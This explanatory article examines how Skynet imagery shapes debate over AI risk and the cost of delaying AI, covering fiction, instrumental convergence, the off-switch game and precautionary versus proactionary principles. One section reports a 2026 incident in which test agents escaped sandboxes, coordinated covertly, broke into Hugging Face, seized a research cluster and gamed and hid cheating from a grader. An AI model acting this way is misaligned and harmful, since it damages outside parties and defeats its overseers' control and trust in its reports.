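# Fear of AI catastrophe and the cost of delay: how "Skynet" rhetoric shapes the debate over AI development

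## Skynet and the two mistakes people fear

Skynet is a fictional military computer network in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. It becomes self-aware, sees humanity as a threat and starts a nuclear war. The name is now shorthand for artificial intelligence (AI) that people can no longer control, and it often comes up in debates over how fast companies and governments should develop the most advanced AI.

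People in that argument fear two mistakes. One is building a machine that escapes human control and does enormous harm. The other is holding back, out of fear of such a machine, a technology that would have cured diseases and saved lives. Guarding harder against one mistake usually makes the other more likely.

### The machine in the film

In the story, Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the American military. A soldier from the future explains in the first film that the new network saw all people as a threat and decided on extermination in a microsecond. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds a timetable, which Kellman and Bahr (2026) recount in *James Cameron tried to warn us*. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and takes control of strategic defense from humans. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. When its operators panic and try to shut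 it down, Skynet attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. During the long war that follows between the survivors and Skynet's robots, Skynet sends killer cyborgs, the Terminators of the title, back in time to murder the leader of the human resistance or his mother.

In the 1991 film, the heroes break into Cyberdyne and destroy the research that would have led to Skynet. Within the story they are clearly right, because a machine from the future has told them what will happen otherwise. (A third film, in 2003, reveals that they only postponed the war.) Any good that Cyberdyne's processor might have done is also lost, but this hardly figures in the plot. Real governments and companies must decide before anyone knows whether the danger is real, so they can also make the mistake of stopping something harmless.

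Stories about creations that turn on their makers are much older than Cameron's. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), about artificial workers who revolt and wipe out humanity, gave English the word "robot". Isaac Asimov, who invented the Three Laws of Robotics to govern his fictional robots, called the fear of such machines the "Frankenstein complex". In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, stops cooperating with the astronauts and turns off their life support. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, credits HAL with planting the idea that machines might grow too intelligent to control. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* traces a line from Frankenstein's creature to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and a history of AI films from the broadcaster KQED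 describes Cameron's series as putting the earlier themes "on steroids".

The same material also contains hope. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, a survey of 300 works of fiction and nonfiction, sorts what people imagine about AI into pairs of hopes and matching fears, such as the hope for a life free of work and the fear of becoming redundant. Whether the hope or the fear prevails depends on control over the AI.

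Skynet was originally the name of a series of British military communications satellites, first launched in November 1969. Most people now think of the other meaning in legost.in's *Skynet*, an online dictionary entry that draws on Wiktionary: "an uncontrollable AI that threatens humanity". Reason's *The Terminator*, a retrospective on the film, treats Skynet and AI as synonyms for anyone who follows pop culture. It also quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, complaining that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo".

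Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, attributes this habit to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to rely on whatever examples come most easily to mind. History holds very few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and laypeople alike borrow from films. The borrowed story then frames the issue, making some features more prominent than others. Presenting AI as Skynet draws attention to weapons, robots and a sudden awakening, and away from medical research and any trouble that would build up slowly.

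### Two ways to be wrong

A company or government must decide whether to go ahead with a powerful new AI system or hold back, without knowing whether the system is dangerous.

| | The system is in fact dangerous | The system is in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Go ahead** | Missed alarm: the harm happens | The benefits arrive on time |
| **Hold back** | The precaution averts the harm | False alarm: the benefits come late or never |

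A missed alarm means going ahead despite a real danger and causing harm, while a false alarm means people go without a benefit because of precautions against a danger that was not there. Much of the debate concerns one form of that lost benefit, the cost of delay, meaning the lives, health and wealth lost because a useful technology arrives later than it could have.

Drug regulators often face the choice in this table. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new heart drug will save 1,000 lives a year if it is sound. The regulator can approve it now or demand another trial, which takes two years and is certain to reveal any hidden defect. If the drug is sound, waiting will lead to 2,000 deaths that it would have prevented. If it is defective, approving it now will kill 10,000 people before doctors notice the defect and the regulator withdraws it.

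The better choice depends on how likely a defect is. If the chance is 5 percent, approving now leads to 500 deaths on average (5 percent of 10,000) and waiting leads to 1,900 (95 percent of 2,000), so the regulator should approve. At 30 percent the figures are 3,000 and 1,400, and waiting is better. Waiting is better whenever the chance is above one in six. Someone who holds to the precautionary principle, the rule that possible serious harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm, might want to wait even at 5 percent.

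The drug example does not fully fit AI. A regulator can pull a bad drug from pharmacies, and the toll stops at 10,000. Some people fear that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, which no recall could undo. The potential loss from delay is larger too. The systems that alarm people most would be superintelligent, meaning they would exceed the best human experts in nearly every field, and they could presumably do a great deal for medicine.

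Regulators can roughly estimate a new drug's odds of failure from how often past drugs have failed, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend.) The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told Stone, of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, "I don't find the argument plausible in the slightest". The drug regulator's calculation would lead to opposite decisions depending on which of these views it was based on.

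The trial is the weakest part of the comparison. In the example, waiting two years helped only because the trial was sure to find the defect. Delaying AI development improves safety only if researchers use the time to learn how to test and align the systems, or if governments use it to prepare. Holding back can also mean much less than a ban. The March 2023 open letter that Drezner mentions, for example, called for a six-month pause.

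### Accident, misuse and war

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Skynet is an extreme case. Its builders wanted a defense network, nobody hijacked it, and they tried to shut it down too late. Loss of control does not require self-awareness, although the film makes that the turning point. Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the deep learning methods behind today's AI and founded the safety nonprofit LawZero, argues in Stone's article that an AI could threaten humanity's existence without being self-aware.

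In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, backed by more than 30 countries and international organizations, separates misuse from loss of control. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* explains that the misuse category covers intentional use of AI to cause harm or commit crimes. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and puts risks such as effects on jobs in a further category, systemic risks. Unreliability could become more serious with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that agents leave people less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

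The distinction matters in practice because a company can guard against a terrorist with a chatbot by screening its customers and blocking dangerous answers, but screening customers does nothing if the system itself is the problem. Still, the same ability can serve both routes. In Bengio's example, a terrorist could use an AI trained in virology to create a pandemic, or the AI could, in theory, devise such a weapon on its own if it saw people as an obstacle. Franzen worries much more about people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans" than about AI acting on its own.

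Military use of AI is a separate issue, but the film blurs the distinction because its runaway machine is a weapons system and its catastrophe is a nuclear war. Kellman and Bahr describe Lavender, an Israeli military system that, according to an intelligence officer who used it, ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says its analysts examine targets independently. A Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived and had a pleasant name. But Lavender's critics object to how an army uses it, and an army can do terrible things with a machine that obeys perfectly. Cameron's own worry seems closer to this than to a machine becoming self-aware, since he called the weaponization of AI the biggest danger in a 2023 interview.

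### Alarm and ridicule

Skynet rhetoric is talk of AI that borrows the film's image of a machine turning on humanity. People use it for opposite purposes, and some use it to warn of danger. Kellman and Bahr report that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for July 22, 2026, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. They also quote Cameron calling the Skynet problem "an actual thing" in a 2024 video, though they grant that nothing like the network in the films is near.

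Others use it to make fun of the alarm. Rich Lowry begins his column, The Daily News' *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026), with the plot of *The Terminator*, and remarks that people who have seen how the film ends are unlikely to give AI custody of their nuclear weapons. The joke is fair but covers only nuclear weapons, and a system that its operators could not shut down might do harm by other means. Lowry does go on to consider killer robots and viruses, which he also doubts. Later he uses the name to warn about a rival, arguing that nobody could trust China to keep a deal to slow research and that the result would be "Skynet, only with Chinese characteristics". The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Drezner quotes, more bluntly described part of the AI safety community as "people who saw Terminator too many times".

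The Frankenstein image also serves different arguments. In one week of September 2026, *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) reported on American lawmakers who wanted guardrails on AI before the midterm elections, and Vice President JD Vance used the image to criticize AI companies for calling for governance of what they keep building (*Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, Times of Oman, 2026).

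People who use these images mostly hold one of three views. The caution-first view is that possible catastrophe justifies slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. According to Franzen, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The benefits-first view is that delay is the larger and more certain harm. Messer (2026) expresses its optimism in *The death of humanity*, predicting, despite the title, "the most magical age in human history". The present-harms view is that stories of doom and salvation both draw attention away from what AI does to people now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that both stories encourage the public to ignore data centers and war machines. Someone who holds this view would object to the table itself, because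 it covers what a future system might do and leaves out harm already under way.

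## The case for caution first

The caution-first view rests on an argument that philosophers and computer scientists developed over about two decades. It concerns the goals of capable systems, the things that almost any goal requires, the limits of training, and the fact that humanity could not try again after going extinct. The argument does not depend on a machine becoming conscious or hating anyone.

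### The argument without the film

Companies build AI agents to get things done, which requires the agents to steer toward a result and change course when something blocks them. Having a goal means only that here. A chess program has the goal of winning because it looks for moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent tries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system's intelligence puts hardly any limit on what its goal could be. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. If he is right, nobody can assume that a machine will be decent because it is very intelligent.

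Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's name for the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on, has money and computing power, and keeps anyone from changing the goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. The robot would have reason to prevent this even without a survival instinct, as long as it could plan well enough to recognize that a shutdown would end the errand.

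The claim covers so many goals because a machine can usually bring about more outcomes while it is running. Suppose it can bring about five different outcomes while it runs, and only one, doing nothing, once someone switches it off. If the outcome it ranks highest is picked at random from the six, it does better by staying on in five cases out of six. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But their theorem is about perfect planners and counts all possible goals alike, while real AI systems plan imperfectly and their developers try hard to choose the goals.

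A great deal depends on whether developers can choose an AI's goals. A modern AI's goals come from training, not from lines of code that developers write. Training scores the system's behavior and adjusts billions of numbers inside it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Different goals can produce the same good behavior in training but lead to different behavior later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on this problem since long before ChatGPT, compare training to evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution favored human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners without calories. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, describes a boat-racing program that earned points for hitting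 targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same few targets over and over, and it outscored human players by about 20 percent without ever finishing the race.

Engineers usually learn from mistakes, including harmless ones like a boat going in circles. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they can no longer learn this way once a system is strong enough to defeat the people trying to correct it. Every test before then involves a system too weak to win. A system that can model its own situation also has a reason to behave well until it can win, a strategy Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". The safety methods would therefore have to work on the first try, in conditions that no test had reproduced.

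These claims leave the conclusion uncertain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split a similar argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. Each added premise that is less than certain lowers the overall probability. Someone who gives each of four claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the conclusion a 41 percent chance, and someone who gives each 50 percent should give it about 6 percent. Even 6 percent is a high risk when the possible outcome is extinction.

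People who take the danger seriously disagree about how to prevent it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and explains and predicts but does not act. Companies may not want this, since customers pay for agents because they act. Russell would keep the goals but leave the machine uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, shows why that might help. Suppose an assistant is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case it is, letting the owner decide is worth 6, because the owner will stop the action whenever it is bad. The uncertain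 machine therefore gains by leaving the off switch alone. But a machine that is already certain gains nothing by letting the owner decide, and one that expects its owner to make mistakes may do better by not deferring. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect anyone to have a workable fix in time.

### Skynet beside the argument

| | Skynet in the films | The caution-first argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Hatred** | Skynet treats all people as a threat | People are in the way of a goal, or simply don't figure in it |
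| **Consciousness** | Self-awareness is the turning point | Skill at planning is enough |
| **Robots** | Skynet fights with armies of machines | Software could act through networks, money and people it persuades |
| **Shutdown** | The operators panic, and Skynet retaliates | Shutdown would prevent the goal, so the system heads it off, ideally before anyone tries |
| **The war** | Humans hold out for decades and can win | Humans would probably stand no chance against a real superintelligence |

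In a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky complained that the press kept illustrating AI risk with the Terminator, and said that nobody sensible on his side expected computers to turn spiteful for no reason. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, similarly distinguishes the indifferent AI in serious accounts of the risk from the malevolent Skynet.

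In response to Yudkowsky's complaint, the pseudonymous blogger skluug argued that the critics have misremembered the film, because Skynet's motive in it is instrumental convergence. The dialogue supports this, since the characters explain Skynet's attack as self-defense and none of them accuses it of spite.

The film is a worse guide to AI consciousness. In *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, written after the events of July 2026, Tuquero (2026) asked several computer scientists whether AI agents had become conscious. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said that agents can "go rogue" for various reasons, but that sentience is not one of them. He called the debate over sentience "a big distraction".

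### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack, and had loosened their safeguards to do so, according to its public disclosure on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account from August, reports that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

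Agents that got stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere. They exploited flaws in an internal service for installing software, which gave them internet access, and they also used the service as a message board. Heavy agent traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it in early July without understanding what the traffic was. By July 8 the agents had a new board running. Tuquero reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in a week. The agents had picked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a likely place to find the solutions, and about 700 of them joined the attack on it.

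From July 10, some agents used login credentials left exposed online, found further security holes, ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Other agents went back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it.

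The days of hacking also did nothing for the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden code by cheating. They had read a paper about the test and inferred that the grader would check how they found the code, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

The damage was limited. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents attacked no weapons or power grids. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's first account described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

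"Skynet Day" is the day after OpenAI's disclosure, by which time the break-in was over. Kellman and Bahr connect the name with the chill people felt when they learned that an AI had acted in ways its makers did not expect. They quote Logan Graham, who heads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, telling colleagues to "remember this moment" as the first true AI safety incident.

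The computer scientist Cal Newport thought the reaction overblown, concluding that "Skynet isn't about to gain sentience". OpenAI had connected a language model to hacking tools, removed the usual restraints and told it to break into things. The model came up with an odd plan, as language models often do, and the tools carried it out. Newport blamed the company's sloppiness, citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about such an incident while racing to catch up with Anthropic.

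Newport is right that the model did not act out of malice, but people in the caution-first camp say so too. Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the model "was just doing what it was optimized to do", and he meant this as a warning about badly specified goals. Russell told Tuquero that the attack was essentially no different from a chess program beating him.

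Newport also wrote before OpenAI published its August findings, which are harder to reconcile with a tool obediently carrying out a strange plan. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. Some agents dropped their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might help the group, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run behind the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted that result, so the incident is good evidence that training can instill aims nobody chose. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents had been set up to hack, had their safeguards lowered, and were aiming only for a passing grade.

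### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in early September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resignation post, in which Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff had, Coxon wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

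It spread further because people still at Anthropic agreed. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon, putting the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees are more concerned.

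Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for marketing, with Anthropic weeks away from selling shares to the public. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon had denied in advance that it was a stunt. Hubinger also qualified his number. "The risk from present models is low", he wrote, as quoted in Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, and his worry was superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself. Coxon likewise told CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI is safe for people to use today. But he was willing to compare AI to science fiction, saying in the same interview that its development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'".

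The percentages deserve less weight than the headlines gave them. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question specified that people had lost control of the AI. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the answers must partly reflect the wording. Axios observes that inside AI companies, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But such uncertainty about extinction is not comforting. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

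In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

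If AI models are safe only because they are weak, that safety lasts only until they become capable enough to be dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later after much fuller access, covers the route that worries Hubinger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

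Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build a superintelligence. If so, the caution-first argument is about something that won't happen. That position was easier to hold in 2025, before what Axios describes as "breathtaking leaps" in AI's ability to work unsupervised, hack and contribute to AI research.

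### Choosing when nobody knows the odds

The drug regulator's calculation requires a probability, and the available estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. Advocates of caution therefore often appeal to decision rules that don't require one.

The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone objects to this form. The strong form requires anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity to prove first that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues invoke the principle by name when they argue for alternatives to AI agents.

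Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every course of action, including precaution. Holding back a medicine, or an AI that might have found one, may also kill people, and nobody can prove in advance that it won't. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time. He partly blames the availability heuristic, which Drezner also blamed for films' influence on this debate.

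Sunstein still proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. Under it, regulators should take a disaster seriously even at low odds, in proportion to its size, and may pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. When nobody can assign odds, regulators may sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. They still have to consider the precaution's costs and whether it creates a catastrophic risk of its own.

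Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, and four colleagues proposed a stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They wrote about genetically modified crops, but their reasoning is general. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery. A bet with good average winnings can be sensible for a gambler who can always play again, but the average means little to one who could be bankrupted in a single night. Small risks of ruin also accumulate, so a 1 percent chance each year becomes about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Taleb and his colleagues therefore reject cost-benefit analysis where harm could spread everywhere and be irreversible, and they place the burden of proof on whoever is taking the risk. They accept ordinary risk management for harms that stay local, in which they include nuclear accidents.

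Advocates of caution have a reply to the objection that delay also leads to deaths. If a cure comes late, people die waiting for it, perhaps a great many, but humanity survives and can still develop it. Extinction would leave no one to develop the cure or use it. The worst result of going ahead is the end of humanity, and the worst result of waiting is years of avoidable deaths, so maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favors waiting.

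The reply works only if waiting carries no risk of ruin itself. If a pause leaves people unable to stop an engineered pandemic, or lets a developer who cares less about safety take the lead, then both options have extinction as their worst case. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer either, and the argument is about probabilities again. It is also somewhat cold to call the deaths from delay recoverable, since the people who die do not recover. How many of those deaths a given cut in extinction risk could justify depends on arithmetic and on whose lives count. Another weakness of Taleb's rule is that someone has to decide which technologies belong in the ruin category, and many scientists thought genetically modified crops did not.

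### What this side asks for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio, Russell, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Russell described the proposal as closer to a demand for adequate safety measures than to a ban in the usual sense. The prohibition would not affect existing systems, including AI for medical research that falls short of superintelligence.

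Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, proposing a worldwide treaty to halt the AI race, with international monitoring of AI chips. They suggest making it illegal to own even nine of the best chips of 2024 without supervision, and they would have governments destroy a rogue data center by force if nothing else worked.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, as Nolan reports, and some company leaders have since said they favor slowing down. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger when he called for a new multinational treaty on AI, Gaydio reports.

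A slowdown or a ban needs a rule for when it ends. The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban it proposes, including a scientific consensus, but it does not specify how to measure that consensus or which scientists would count. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no test on a weaker system can settle whether a stronger one is safe, it is hard to see what evidence could produce a consensus.

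## The case that delay costs lives

Proponents of the benefits-first view point to the people who would die while a ban on superintelligence was in force. About 62 million people die each year (roughly 170,000 a day), including around 10 million from cancer. If advanced AI would bring cures sooner, delaying it means that some people die of diseases that could have been treated. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths "a form of murder".

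### Victims nobody can name

When a dangerous drug reaches the market, doctors can identify patients it killed and the families can sue, but nobody can identify a patient who died because a cure came three years later than it might have. Econlib (2007), an economics website, treats this as an opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by choosing one thing over another. Progress that never happens matters as much as a visible loss, but no one complains about it. The Technium, a blog by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, likewise argues that the harm from standing still may show only over time. This gives officials an incentive to delay, since voters will blame them for a disaster they allowed but hardly ever for a treatment they delayed.

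Lost growth is just as hard to see. Andreessen holds that technology is the only lasting source of growth. An economy growing 2 percent a year is 2.7 times its original size after 50 years, while one growing 3 percent is 4.4 times as large. That gap comes from a permanent slowdown, and a temporary delay causes a much smaller, though still serious, loss. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 3 percent and a country waits five years to adopt it, its economy will afterwards be about 5 percent smaller than it would have been, and the percentage gap will not widen.

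This side also says that the harm of waiting is more certain than the harm people fear from AI. That is only partly right, because the deaths are certain but nobody knows how many of them faster AI would prevent. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) there is a 30 percent chance that delaying AI by a year also delays, by a year, treatments that would halve cancer deaths. The expected loss is then 1.5 million lives from cancer alone, and anyone who proposes a pause needs to address losses of that size.

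### The proactionary principle

Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) offers opponents of delay a counterpart to the precautionary principle. More is a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, which hopes to overcome human limits through technology. He moves the burden of proof from innovators to those who want to restrict a technology, and asks them to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms. His principle puts known threats to health ahead of hypothetical ones and gives natural risks the same weight as technological ones. It also calls for every restriction to include a trigger for officials to reconsider it later.

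Like Sunstein, More complains that defenders of precaution overlook the harm of going without a technology. He argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, we would not have chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

The principle can support either side of the debate over superintelligence. It favors going ahead because cancer is a known threat and an AI takeover is a hypothetical one. But it also allows restrictions where a harm is both severe and significantly probable, and it ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones. It discounts a harm only as far as people could adapt to it, and they could not adapt to extinction. Under More's criteria, someone who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent could therefore support a slowdown, but someone who agrees with Chiang could not.

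### Technopanics and the origin of a fear

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, popularized "technopanic," this side's word for excessive alarm. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines it as an "intense public, political, and academic response" to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. The idea comes from sociologists' work on moral panics, and Thierer's examples concern the internet's supposed dangers to children, privacy and security.

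The arguments behind these panics describe something frightening, assert that a technology will cause it, and conclude that the government must restrict the technology. Thierer objects that the second step often lacks evidence and that the conclusion overlooks milder remedies, such as education. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the term "technopanic" to AI and calls 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for such panics.

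On this account, fiction shapes alarm about AI. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, traces that alarm from the myth of Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the red-eyed robot that illustrates newspaper stories. *Waiting for Skynet*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, complains that the film's plot has gone from "enjoyable kitsch" to a matter for serious debate. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, said respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "science fiction narrative". TechSpot reports that he also thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely.

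Huang thinks the warnings themselves harm people. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports the argument that they can create shortages of critical workers, presumably by scaring people away from jobs that AI is supposed to take. For example, Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 that we stop training radiologists, but hospitals still need more of them.

The argument that fear of AI can be discounted because it comes from fiction holds in a weak form. Alarm is evidence of danger only if people would be less alarmed without the danger. If films would make 60 percent of the public fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, a poll finding that 60 percent are afraid is not evidence of danger. But if specialists are, say, twice as likely to raise the alarm when a danger is real as when it is not, someone who thought the danger 5 percent likely should raise that estimate to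 about 9.5 percent after hearing them.

The strong form, that the danger is unreal because the fear came from films, is the genetic fallacy of judging a belief by its origin. Andreessen concedes that there can be real cause for concern behind a moral panic. He instead dismisses extinction on the grounds that AI is not alive, and so can no more want something than a toaster can. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't alive, and instrumental convergence requires only a system that steers toward a result.

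The fear is also older than the film. In a talk around 1951, Alan Turing predicted that machines would at some stage take control. He illustrated the point with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but he also gave a reason that readers can assess without knowing the novel, which was that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

Another problem with Andreessen's history of moral panics is that it relies on Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scares about new technologies. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, asked where in the archive he could find the people who had correctly predicted bad outcomes. Because the archive collects failed warnings, it can't be used to estimate how often warnings fail.

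Andreessen also questions motives, dividing advocates of regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". During Prohibition, the Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while the bootleggers got rich from the ban. In AI, he argues, the bootleggers are executives who want rules that would keep out smaller competitors. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025, accusing it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Some companies may well be doing this, but Andreessen invests in AI and Huang sells the chips, so the same suspicion about money applies to them.

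Sacks had made a better argument in August 2025, writing that the pessimists had expected one leading model to improve itself, leave the others behind and become a godlike superintelligence, but that the top companies' models were similar in capability. The argument at least checks a forecast against events. It counts against a sudden takeover by one company's model, but much less against loss of control, which any of several evenly matched companies could cause.

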